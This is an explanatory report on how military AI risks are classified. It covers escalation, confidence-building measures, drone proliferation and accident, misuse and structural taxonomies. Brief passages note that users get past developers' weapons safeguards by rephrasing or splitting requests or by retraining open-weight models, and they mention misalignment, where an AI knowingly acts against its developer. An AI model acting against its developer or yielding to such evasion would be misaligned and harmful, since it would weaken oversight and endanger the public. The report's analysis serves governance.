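# How risks from military AI are classified, and why the classification matters for governance

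## Military AI, escalation and confidence-building measures

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that armed forces use for any task, from logistics and intelligence to target selection, early warning and weapons. Its risks include software that fails in unfamiliar conditions, crises that unfold faster than diplomats can respond, and the spread of new weapons among armed groups. Governments and researchers have developed several schemes that classify these risks by what causes the harm, by who causes it or by its consequences. A ministry that classifies an incident as a technical failure will look for better testing, but if it classifies the same incident as escalation, it will look for a way to talk to the other side. Diplomatic forums divide their work along similar lines, so a risk's category can also determine who discusses it and whether it is discussed at all.

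### What armed forces use AI for

Much of the military use of AI involves no weapon. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), a survey for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), lists supply planning, predicting when equipment will break, training, recruitment and medical support alongside command and combat. Four uses are most directly relevant to conflict between states.

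In intelligence analysis, software searches imagery and communications traffic for things a human analyst might miss. The best-known case is the US military's Project Maven, begun in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video. Its successor, the Maven Smart System, which NATO bought in 2025, is also used as a decision-support system, meaning software that analyses information or recommends actions to a commander, who formally decides. Autonomous movement lets a vehicle continue its task when it loses contact with its operator. Some drones in the war in Ukraine steer themselves over the last stretch to a target after jamming has cut the pilot's radio link. For early warning, Ukraine runs Sky Fortress, a network of thousands of microphones with software that recognises the engine noise of approaching drones.

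Early warning matters most where nuclear weapons are involved. It is then part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people, sensors and networks through which a state detects an attack and orders or withholds the use of nuclear weapons. Several nuclear-armed states have declared that they have no plans to bring AI into nuclear decision-making, though Persi Paoli and colleagues caution that secrecy makes any detailed discussion of AI in NC3 partly speculative. A pledge about the decision also does not settle how software may handle the data a leader uses to make it.

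### What "risk" means, and why it is hard to measure

The *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), which the US standards agency NIST is now revising, defines risk as the probability of an event combined with the magnitude of its consequences. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply, so a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing a thousand lives counts the same as the certain loss of ten.

The other common definition comes from ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018, confirmed in 2023), which defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". An effect is any deviation from the expected, good or bad, according to the standard's notes, as reproduced in the European Union Agency for Railways' glossary entry *Risk*. This definition doesn't require a number, but it does require specifying whose objectives are at stake. An army that keeps its rival uncertain about what its drones will do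 autonomously may serve its own objectives while increasing the rival's risk.

NIST's version works well for events that recur and can be counted, but wars between major powers are very rare. *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (National Academies, 2023) concludes that there are too few past cases to support empirical estimates of probability. Even a longer record would be a poor guide because adversaries adapt, so a measure that closes one path to war may change what the other side does next. Jane Booker, writing in a Johns Hopkins APL volume on nuclear deterrence, calls the failure of deterrence a "data-poor" problem, in which experts must both define the problem and supply the evidence.

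Analysts can still break a path to war into steps. The second phase of the same study, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), describes how to compute the probability of a scenario as a series of conditional probabilities. For a drone that strays over a border, the sum might run:

P(stray, retaliation and war) = P(stray) × P(retaliation, given the stray) × P(war, given the stray and the retaliation)

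Multiplying the three estimates makes the assumptions visible, but it also compounds their errors. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three, the product could be wrong by a factor of 27. NIST also warns that being unable to measure an AI risk does not imply that the risk is either high or low.

### What a taxonomy does

When nobody can put firm numbers on events, it matters a good deal which events are listed and how they are grouped. A risk taxonomy divides risks into named classes by a stated principle. Sorting by source groups events by what caused them, such as a coding fault or an operator's misplaced trust. Sorting by actor groups them by who acted and with what intent, and sorting by consequence groups them by the harm that resulted.

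*Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2022), a framing paper for UNIDIR, distinguishes why a system failed from what the failure led to. Similar failures can have very different consequences. A program that misclassifies what it sees may send spare parts to the wrong unit, or it may report civilian buses to a drone's remote command as military vehicles. *AI and International Security* (Puscas, 2023) develops this distinction into six classes in two parts.

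One event can also belong to several classes. Suppose a hostile intelligence service inserts corrupted examples into the data on which a state trains its air-defence software, and the system later fires on a neighbour's patrol aircraft. The event is a cybersecurity failure if classified by source. It is misuse if classified by actor, because someone who controls or has access to an AI system caused harm on purpose. It is escalation if classified by consequence, between two states that may have had no prior dispute. An official who knows only one of these labels will miss part of the remedy.

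Classes can also overlap within a single scheme. The National Academies committee named seven classes of paths to nuclear war: preventive, preemptive, escalatory, catalytic, accidental, unauthorised and misinformed. It added that the classes are neither mutually exclusive nor complete. If a computer fault produces a false warning of attack and a leader acts on it, that path fits both the accidental and misinformed classes.

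### Kinds of escalation

*Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study by the policy research organisation RAND for the US Air Force, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Whether an act counts as escalation therefore depends partly on what the participants believe. In the Second World War, American submarines went from sinking few Japanese merchant ships to wrecking Japan's economy without any single attack that changed the terms of the war, whereas the firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 changed them in one night.

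Deliberate escalation occurs when a state knowingly widens or intensifies a conflict. Germany did so in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare, hoping to strangle the British economy. States usually try to prevent deliberate escalation through deterrence, which means convincing the other side that escalating will leave it worse off than holding back.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when a state deliberately does something it does not expect the other side to see as escalation, but the other side does. In late 1950, United Nations forces drove north through Korea, and Washington dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. Beijing had tried to signal that it would, but too subtly, and did not realise that the Americans had missed the message. Threats do little to prevent this kind of escalation, because nobody has chosen to escalate. RAND argues that the adversary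 must first learn where the other side's thresholds lie, and only then can it perhaps be deterred. But explaining one's thresholds can mean admitting where one is weak. In the 1980s, the American political scientist Barry Posen could warn that NATO attacks on Soviet radars and missile submarines might make Moscow fear a nuclear first strike, but Soviet leaders could hardly have given that warning themselves.

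Accidental escalation follows from an event nobody ordered, such as a malfunction or operator error. On 24 August 1940, a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz. RAND also counts cases in which troops deliberately do something their national leaders never intended. Reliable design, clear rules of engagement and better training reduce the danger, and most of that work falls to front-line units and engineers rather than to central command.

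RAND treats the three kinds of escalation as ideal types, which makes sense for AI because a single incident can involve more than one kind. If a president orders a strike because warning software reported an attack that wasn't happening, the escalation is partly accidental and partly deliberate.

A misperception is a false belief about another state's intentions, capabilities or actions, such as China's belief in 1950 that the United States had understood its warnings. A miscalculation is a bad decision based on faulty information, analysis or expectations. A state can miscalculate even when it escalates deliberately. Germany, for example, knew that its submarine campaign was an escalation but misjudged how soon the United States would enter the war.

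Writers on AI differ in how broadly they use "inadvertent". Puscas uses it narrowly, for an intentional act that has an escalatory effect the actor did not intend. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, in a report for the Washington think tank CNAS (2021), use "inadvertent war" and "inadvertent conflict" more loosely, to include cases caused by the limits of machine learning. The narrow sense is more useful for choosing a remedy. It classes a drone straying over a border after its navigation failed as accidental escalation, and reserves inadvertent escalation for cases such as a patrol that a commander sent on purpose and the neighbour took for the start of an attack.

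Miscalculation and unintended escalation were among the main concerns in the views that states sent to the UN Secretary-General in 2025, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026). Persi Paoli and colleagues describe the extreme case, a "flash war" in which two sides' systems react to each other in microseconds and a crisis intensifies before any commander can step in. This remains a scenario, and they give no example of it happening.

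History gives some grounds for calm. Lin-Greenberg (2024), in *Wars are not accidents*, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that leaders often hold back. American leaders did not retaliate when Soviet troops shot down a US spy plane during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and Iran's large missile and drone attack on Israel in April 2024 did not start a full-scale war. The argument holds up well for how wars start but less well for how they grow, as Korea and the Blitz show. It also depends on leaders having the time and freedom to hold back. Puscas likewise observes that clashes below the threshold of war rarely escalate because human commanders look for a way out, but adds that an AI system's outputs may be less flexible.

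Another risk is proliferation, the spread of AI-enabled weapons, or of weapons that AI helps to make, to more states or to armed groups. Much of the technology is commercial or open-source, so a group can adapt it without buying a weapon. Persi Paoli and colleagues also point to the diversion of military-grade systems into the illegal market, a danger that lasts until an army has taken its old equipment out of service and disposed of it properly.

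### Confidence-building measures

A confidence-building measure (CBM) is a usually voluntary step between states, such as notification or a hotline, that reduces mistrust and the chance of unintended conflict. A state can take one alone, with a single rival or within a large group. The main families are:

- information exchange, in which states tell each other about their forces, budgets or doctrine;
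- notification, or advance warning of exercises and movements that might look like preparations for an attack;
- communication links between leaders or military headquarters;
- limits on activity, which restrict what forces do, where or how close to each other;
- observation, in which one state's officers watch another's exercises.

The Cold War produced examples of each. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive, and in June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, the hotline. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 followed years of collisions and near-misses between the American and Soviet navies. It did not require either side to give up ships, but it barred them from simulating attacks on one another, prescribed signals for manoeuvring at close quarters and set up yearly meetings between the navies.

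Confidence-building measures entered diplomatic language with the Helsinki conference of 1975, where, as Puscas recounts, 35 states adopted a first generation of European measures. They agreed to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops, while inviting observers remained voluntary. At Stockholm in 1986, they lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, extended the notice to 42 days, made observers compulsory at the larger exercises, and allowed states to demand inspections that the host could not refuse. The Vienna Document, first adopted in 1990 and last revised in 2011, added a yearly exchange of data on forces and major weapons and lowered the notification threshold to 9,000 troops.

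Unlike confidence-building measures (CBMs), arms control limits the forces themselves. The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, for example, capped NATO and Warsaw Pact states at 20,000 battle tanks per side. Such a cap is of little use unless each side can check the other's numbers, so arms control needs verification. CBMs can include inspections, as those agreed at Stockholm did, but many work without them.

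Much of the appeal of confidence-building measures (CBMs) for AI comes from the difficulty of inspecting software, since inspectors can count tanks but can't easily tell what a program can do. Puscas considers a blanket ban on military AI unrealistic and notes that CBMs need not restrict a state's development of the technology, but insists that they cannot replace binding treaties. Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest notifying other states of certain AI-enabled exercises and creating a channel for reporting accidents and near-misses. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, gives another reason for interest in CBMs: psychology and organisational behaviour will shape nuclear risk more than the technology will, and CBMs work on people and organisations.

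However, the Cold War model may need changes to work for military AI. Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney (2020), in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that confidence-building measures will succeed without adaptation. They note that states without combat experience of a new technology cannot be sure how it changes the unwritten rules of warfare. Satellites can detect an exercise with 13,000 troops but not a software update, and an essay in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, argues that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing.

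CBMs also have older weaknesses. States have applied them selectively, used them to deceive, or dropped them after a change of government. Measures that work against one kind of escalation can also encourage another. RAND warns that steps to prevent inadvertent escalation may signal a reluctance to fight, and so tempt an adversary to escalate deliberately.

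## Sorting by intent into accidents, misuse and structural risk

Analysts of AI often start by sorting risks by intent, because threats can deter someone who means to do harm but cannot prevent a sensor fault. Misuse is deliberate, whereas in an accident the system behaves in a way that nobody intended. An armed group that fits target-recognition software to a drone and flies it into a barracks is misusing AI. If an air-defence program mistakes an airliner for a missile, that is an accident, whatever the technical reason for the error.

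In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, an essay for Lawfare, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) accepted accidents and misuse as classes of risk but thought that the two missed a great deal. Harm usually follows a long chain of decisions, and the two labels describe only the last step, when a person misuses the system or the system malfunctions. Remedies then focus on that step too. Governments write ethical guidelines for users and engineers, restrict obviously dangerous technology and punish culprits, but don't address whatever made the harm likely.

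The essay's historical example is the European railway system of 1914. Armies mobilised on interlocking timetables, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped turn a crisis among largely defensive powers into a general war, though the essay acknowledges that historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them, so neither "accident" nor "misuse" would describe their part in the war.

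Zwetsloot and Dafoe called the missing element structural risk, which arises from how AI changes incentives and relations between actors, with no single fault or wrongdoer. One way to recognise it is to ask whether a more careful engineer or a less malicious user would have prevented most of the danger. If so, the older labels of accident and misuse are enough. If the danger would have stayed about the same, it comes from the situation. They compare this to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set it off.

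### When every system works as designed

Nuclear deterrence depends on a secure second strike, the ability to hit back after absorbing an attack. States protect that ability by hiding missiles on submarines and mobile launchers. AI could help a rival find these missiles by collecting and processing far more sensor data than human analysts can.

Suppose a state has 20 mobile launchers, and its rival can find and destroy each with probability p, independently of the others. On average, 20 × (1 − p) launchers survive an attack, and the chance that none survives is p²⁰.

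| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | about 1 in a million |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |

The step from 90 to 95 per cent nearly triples the chance that the other state loses every launcher, though it might look modest to the engineers who achieve it. Assuming independence is also optimistic for the defender, because the launchers of one army share habits and hiding places, so software that learns to spot one may spot many. But decoys would help, and a launcher that is found may still survive.

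Even the fear that its launchers might be vulnerable gives their owner reason to keep them on higher alert or to strike first in a crisis, even if it wants only to defend itself. The resulting war might involve no AI weapons. Nobody has made a technical mistake, and the state that built the sensors may have wanted only to protect its own cities. Better testing would make matters worse by making the sensors more accurate. Any remedy has to involve both states, for example an agreement on areas where neither will hunt for the other's submarines.

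The essay offered the second-strike case as an illustration and left open how plausible it was. The case is useful for classification even if it is unlikely, because it shows that a risk can exist without any accident or misuse.

### Race pressure

Incentives also affect how people build and use AI. In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, and commentators at first blamed its vision software. Later investigations showed that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an over-sensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. More skilled engineers might have helped, but they would have worked under the same pressure.

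A legislature or court can relieve this competitive pressure within a country by imposing the same rules on every competitor, but no authority can do that for rival armies. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who thought the United States would turn to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage "because they're operating at machine speed". A general may knowingly field an unreliable system because being slower than the enemy seems worse.

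How much confidence-building measures can help here depends on what each side wants. If both have the preference that Work described, each will hold back as long as it expects the other to. They would race only if they doubted each other's restraint, so exchanging information about doctrine and testing could prevent a race. But if each side gains from fielding early whatever the other does, reassurance won't stop them, and they need a limit that both can verify. Governments may not know which situation they are in.

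Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that the better autonomous weapons work, the more pressure armies will feel to use them and the harder it will be to keep a person involved in each decision.

States find it hard to agree on collective limits. According to the Lawfare essay, they need a common definition of the problem, a consensus on where to draw lines, technical means of monitoring them and a credible way to punish violations. The essay cites the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 and the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals as evidence that rivals sometimes reach such agreements. The missile treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002.

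### Misuse and the spread of weapons

Misuse and proliferation belong together because the opportunities for misuse grow as more people gain access to a technology. The best figures are for drones. *What's driving conflict today?* (2025), a review by ACLED, which records political violence worldwide, counts 469 non-state armed groups that had used drones in an attack in the previous five years. Of these, 58 did so for the first time in 2025. Armed groups operated drones in at least 17 countries that year, including Myanmar, Mexico, Colombia and Syria.

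Since 411 of those groups had already used drones before 2025, much of the recent growth may lie in how often groups attack. Regional figures fit that reading:

- In Colombia, monitors recorded one drone attack in 2023, 38 in 2024 and 149 in 2025, according to The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026). The defence ministry counted none, 61 and 333.
- Across Latin America, monitors recorded roughly 670 armed-drone events between 2018 and August 2026. More than 72 per cent came after the start of 2025, as Greater Belize Media's *Drones Are Becoming Organized Crime's Weapon of Choice Across Latin America* reports.
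- In Africa, analysts recorded nearly 60 insurgent drone attacks in 2025, almost three times the number in 2024, according to ADF Magazine, a publication of the US military's Africa Command.

The gap between the two Colombian counts shows how much depends on who is counting, but both rise steeply.

These figures count drones, whether or not they carry AI. Many are commercial models that groups have turned into weapons, and a person can steer one without any AI on board. The figures show that drones have spread, and that a group that later obtains autonomous guidance will already have drones to put it on. It is less clear whether groups can obtain that guidance. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a Russian drone, the V2U, that has flown autonomously under jamming and selected targets independently. It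 also found that Russian drone projects often begin with civilian engineers and volunteers working at "garage" level, and that the state finances and mass-produces the designs that succeed in battle. An armed group could set up similar workshops but would find it much harder to match the state's financing and mass production. Even Ukraine has achieved only partial autonomy, with people still central to decisions to attack, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*.

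Outside help can close some of the gap. ISS Africa's *Drones as weapons* finds that the drones a group acquires seem to depend on its external support, the territory and transport routes it controls, and its members' technical skill. ADF Magazine reports that in Somalia, both al-Shabaab and the local branch of Islamic State are working with Yemen's Houthi rebels to develop drones. Smaller states can buy complete armed drones from foreign manufacturers, but that hasn't given them a lasting lead. *Lessons from Africa's Drone Wars* (Allen, 2026) argues that easier access to drones has given non-state actors an advantage and that African governments will need several layers of defence.

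Technology may also make up for organisational weakness. *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (Ruberry, 2026) cites analysts who believe the global jihadi movement is too fractured to repeat attacks as sophisticated as those of 11 September 2001, but that new technologies make the terrorist threat equally dangerous. Counts of attacks cannot confirm this judgement, because it concerns what groups could do.

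Software spreads more easily than aircraft. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it. The developer can't monitor or withdraw the copies, and users can retrain the model to answer requests it used to refuse. When a model runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can watch for suspicious use and close accounts.

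AI models can also now find and exploit software flaws with little human help, so a small group needs fewer specialists to attack an army's supply network. The same ability creates a structural risk between states. A government that expects to need access to a rival's network during a crisis has to break in beforehand, and the rival can't easily tell whether the intrusion is preparation or an attack. Scholars call this the cybersecurity dilemma. Zwetsloot and Dafoe warned that AI could make it worse if attackers gained more from the technology than defenders did.

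Help with making biological or chemical weapons would be the most dangerous form of misuse, and it is also the hardest to measure. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes the *International AI Safety Report 2026* as finding that AI systems can "lower existing expertise barriers" by combining scattered information and tailoring advice. A summary of the same report by BISI, a British research group, says that OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, did better than 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Making a weapon also takes materials and practical skill, but the test covers knowledge that once required years of training, and o3 is no longer among the strongest models. Direct evidence remains thin, partly because running or publishing a study of AI help with weapons may break national security laws or treaties.

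### Reaching armed groups

Confidence-building measures between rival states do little to prevent misuse by armed groups, which haven't signed the agreements, don't take part in hotlines and don't notify anyone of their exercises. More importantly, the measures exist to correct misunderstandings, and a group that flies an explosive drone into a police station wants its victims to understand what it has done. Threats of punishment are also weaker when nobody can identify the attacker. Drones that work without a data link may leave few operator logs or video feeds behind, as Small Wars Journal points out.

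Ceasefires are a partial exception, because armed groups sign them. *Integrating Uncrewed Aerial Systems into Ceasefire Agreements* (Khotcholava, 2026) sets out options for mediators, negotiators and monitors dealing with drones. But a ceasefire can bind only a group that is willing to negotiate, and many of the groups in the drone counts are criminal gangs.

Most other tools work through the states and companies that groups depend on. Export controls stop suppliers from selling to the wrong buyer. They work better for large weapons than for small ones. The Missile Technology Control Regime, through which 35 states coordinate their controls, is strictest on missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. A commercial quadcopter with a grenade attached is far below that threshold. Controls are even weaker against open-weight models, because nobody needs to buy or ship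 a file that is already public.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, is the main legal instrument against non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Every state must make it a crime for such actors to make, acquire or use these weapons, or for anyone to help them do so, and must control the relevant materials and exports. Because the Council acted under its binding powers, the duty applies even to states that never joined the weapons treaties. The resolution could apply to someone who uses an AI model to help a group build a biological weapon, but it doesn't specify what a government should require of the model's developer. It covers drones only if they are specially designed to deliver one of the three kinds of weapon, which excludes nearly all the drone attacks monitors have counted.

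Drones carrying ordinary explosives are instead the responsibility of the counter-terrorism bodies that the Council created under Resolution 1373 in 2001. On 11 September 2026, the Council met to discuss terrorism, including militants' use of AI and drones. Its members were due to adopt their first presidential statement on terrorism in five years, after reportedly tense talks over which groups to name and what to say about technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). The Berlin Memorandum, which is voluntary, contains more than two dozen recommendations on terrorist use of drones. ISS Africa notes that they include considering possible drone attacks in routine risk assessments.

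AI developers can limit misuse by people whom no treaty binds. ASIS International reports that several major developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 to keep them from helping with biological and chemical weapons. According to BISI, users can still get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. Safeguards are probably more effective against amateurs than against patient, well-funded groups, and someone who can modify an open-weight model can remove them.

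### Intent in the MIT AI Risk Repository

*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), the largest attempt to catalogue AI risks, separates intent from who acted. It collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks in a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and codes 1,480 of them by three aspects of their cause, called entity, intent and timing. Entity is whether a human or an AI system made the decision or took the action that caused the risk. Intent is whether the actor expected the outcome while pursuing a goal. Timing is whether the risk occurs before or after deployment.

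| Question | Share of risks |
|---|---|
| Entity | AI 42%, human 38%, other 21% |
| Intent | intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, the rest unspecified |
| Timing | after deployment 62%, before deployment 13%, other 25% |

The scheme has three questions with three possible answers each, which gives 27 combinations. Misuse is human and intentional, while a typical accident is unintentional. An AI system can also act intentionally in this scheme, so it can include misalignment, where a system knowingly acts against its developer's wishes. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) likewise separates misalignment from accidents.

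Structural risk has no combination of codes of its own. The missile launcher example would be coded as human because people built the sensors, unintentional because they didn't expect the rival's fear, and post-deployment because that fear arose after deployment. An operator's error in typing coordinates would get the same three codes, although the two cases need different remedies. The repository does include races between developers or states, but in its other half, which sorts risks by the type of hazard or harm. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that assigning each risk to humans or AI simplifies risks that arise from the interaction between the two.

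*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) has no military category, so it doesn't show what share of its risks concern military use. The nearest subdomain combines cyberattacks, the development or use of weapons, and mass harm. In the 2025 update, when the database held 1,612 risks, this subdomain made up 5 per cent of them and competitive dynamics made up 1 per cent. The 5 per cent includes civilian cybercrime and leaves out military problems filed elsewhere, such as an officer's excessive trust in a decision-support system. The repository also excludes frameworks confined to a single sector, which rules out taxonomies written only for armed forces.

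The number of entries is a poor guide to a risk's importance. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 272 experts assessed the repository's 24 subdomains. They placed competitive dynamics among the five risks with the most severe expected harms over five years, along with weapons and cyberattacks. They also gave each of 18 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies take no further measures. The survey's definition of catastrophe included financial losses above $100 billion as well as more than a million deaths, so these numbers are not estimates of the chance of war. The results do suggest that taxonomies cover races less than specialists think they should.

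Reported incidents differ in profile from the risks in the catalogue. An earlier edition of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* classed 51 per cent of incidents as intentional and only 2 per cent as arising before deployment. Fraud and similar schemes accounted for 329 of the 426 incidents involving malicious actors. The tracker provides little evidence of how often military AI goes wrong, because armies may keep their failures secret, while fraud victims can complain publicly.

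### Structure as a class or a cause

One objection to a separate structural class is that incentives usually cause harm through accidents or misuse. The Uber crash was an accident, even though competition helped to cause it. If researchers publish a powerful model to advance their reputations and someone else uses it to spread disinformation, the result is misuse with a structural cause. On this view, "structural" describes a cause of accidents and misuse and shouldn't be a third category beside them.

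Whittlestone and a co-author largely accept the point in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*. They treat structure mainly as a perspective that an analyst can take on any risk, including an accident or a misuse, so it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural. A better question is how far a change in incentives would reduce a particular risk, compared with other measures. But they also identify cases that need neither malice nor incompetence, such as the loss of a secure second strike. Structure is therefore usually a cause of risk, but a structural class is still needed for cases in which nothing else has gone wrong.

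Other schemes handle the problem differently. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) separates the risks themselves from "cross-cutting risk factors", which contribute to several risks at once. Race pressure fits that description well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) sorts risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Its systemic class covers the effects of widespread deployment across society and the economy, so it doesn't replace a class about rivalry between armies.

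Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) keeps a structural class for harms "where no single agent is at fault", and groups risks by the kind of mitigation they need. The paper concentrates on misuse and misalignment, partly because each structural risk often requires its own approach. That focus is reasonable for a company's technical staff. If a government copied it, race pressure could end up as no one's responsibility, because engineers would leave it to diplomats, who might consider it a technical problem.

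"Misuse" is a hard category to apply in war, where armed forces do harm on purpose and often lawfully. Defining it as any deliberate harm would include every attack with an AI-enabled weapon, but enemies would disagree about which attacks to include if it covered only wrongful harm. The MIT repository, for example, lists lethal autonomous weapons under "malicious actors and misuse", although a national army may be using them. For military purposes, the laws of war offer a firmer test of misuse than malice.

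There are also degrees of fault between an accident and a deliberate wrong. A comment on Whittlestone's essay uses a legal scale that runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to pure accident. Suppose a commander under pressure to match an enemy fields a targeting program that has never been tested in snow, and it kills civilians in a blizzard. The commander didn't want those deaths but knew, or should have known, that they could happen. Race pressure tends to produce such cases, and classifying them only as accident or misuse hides the degree of fault.

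The choice of label also affects who gets the blame. In a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observed that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. The structural label can help in diplomacy, because a rival may be more willing to discuss a problem when the label doesn't accuse anyone. It also gives the government that sent the untested program into the snow a way to avoid blame.

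## Sorting by the level at which harm occurs

When an untested targeting program kills civilians in a blizzard, lawyers ask whether the attack was lawful, engineers ask why the program failed, and diplomats worry about how the other side will respond. Some schemes make each of these concerns a class of its own, according to the level at which the harm occurs. Morgan, Boudreaux and colleagues (2020), in *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, use three levels:

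| Level | Risks |
|---|---|
| Ethical and legal | breaches of the law of armed conflict; gaps in accountability; affronts to human dignity; harm to human rights and privacy |
| Operational | too much or too little trust in a system; hacking and corrupted data; accidents and unexpected interactions |
| Strategic | readier use of force; escalation that is harder to manage; proliferation; weaker nuclear deterrence |

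Morgan and colleagues interviewed 29 experts and reviewed what campaigners, companies, engineers and governments had written. They showed the experts short scenarios of military AI use and asked how plausible each was and what could go wrong. The experts worried mainly about dangerous errors, a greater chance of war and excessive trust in machines. Those worries are mostly operational and strategic, so the ethical class seems to come more from the public debate. The work ended in September 2018, before armed forces had today's language models. The researchers acknowledge that many of the risks could fit in more than one class.

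### Civilian harm and the law

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, limits how the parties fight once a conflict has begun. The principle of distinction requires them to aim only at combatants and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as checking a target again or waiting until a street is empty.

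Proportionality depends on what the attacker expected, so the number of dead alone does not determine whether an attack was lawful. A commander who had good reason to think a building held only soldiers, and who checked as far as was feasible, may have acted lawfully even if civilians died there. If the commander had ignored a report that the building had become a clinic, the attack would probably have been unlawful.

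Human Rights Watch and other critics argue that fully autonomous weapons cannot meet these tests. They say software can't tell a frightened civilian from a threatening enemy or weigh a life against a military gain. Defenders reply that some places, such as the open ocean, have few civilians. This refutes the claim that every autonomous weapon is unlawful, but does little to weaken the case against using them in cities.

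Critics also fear that nobody will be held responsible for what such a weapon does. The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* says that legal duties fall on the person who uses a weapon, not on the weapon. This answer works well when the user could have foreseen the harm. It is less convincing when several systems interact in a way nobody predicted, or when it is unclear whether the user is the officer who switched the weapon on, the commander who chose the area or the engineer who set its limits.

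The argument from human dignity is different because it would still apply even if the software improved. On this view, a machine should never decide to kill a person, even where a soldier could lawfully have fired the same shot.

### Failures in operation

Operational failures can kill people without breaking any law or causing a dispute between states. During the Gulf War in 1991, the battleship USS Missouri released decoys against a suspected Iraqi missile. An automatic gun on a nearby American ship, the USS Jarrett, detected the decoys, opened fire and hit the Missouri with four rounds. In 2003, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing its two crew, and another Patriot incident killed a US Navy pilot. Morgan and colleagues attribute the Patriot incidents to automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough checking. If a battery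 had shot down a neutral country's airliner, the same misplaced trust would also have raised a legal question about precautions and a strategic one about retaliation.

Testing systems one at a time can miss failures that arise when they interact. In the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading programs reacted to one another, and the Dow Jones index fell sharply within minutes. Armies that connect sensors, planning software and weapons can create similar interactions, and secrecy makes it harder for one team to know what another team's software will do.

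### What Americans would accept

The researchers surveyed about 2,500 people in the United States to learn how the public saw these risks. They recruited respondents through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Respondents answered nine questions about themselves and 26 about military AI, many of which asked whether a particular use would be ethically permissible.

| Use by the US military | Agree | Disagree |
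|---|---|---|
| Missiles that find and destroy targets without human authorisation | 17% | almost 70% |
| Autonomous drones attacking enemy combatants | 45% | 33% |
| Autonomous weapons when an enemy without them is winning | 40% | 36% |
| Autonomous weapons when an enemy with them is winning | 67% | 13% |
| A program that locates enemy targets | 87% | 6% |
| A program that advises commanders how to attack | 58% | 11% |

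Support for autonomous weapons among respondents rose by 27 percentage points when the enemy was also using them. Morgan and colleagues see a danger of escalation in this, because once one side crosses a threshold, the other feels entitled to follow. Although 53 per cent of respondents wanted the United States to work with other countries to ban autonomous weapons, 63 per cent supported continued investment in military AI.

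With 2,500 respondents, a result near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about two percentage points at 95 per cent confidence. That margin covers only chance variation and assumes the researchers picked people at random. People who do paid tasks online may differ from other Americans in ways that a larger sample would not correct. The survey also measured what people found permissible in 2018, which may not match how they would react during a war.

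Locating targets, the most popular use in the table, is also one of the hardest to classify. Software that only analyses data can't fire at anyone, but a commander may attack on its advice without time to judge whether the advice is good.

### Whose risk is it?

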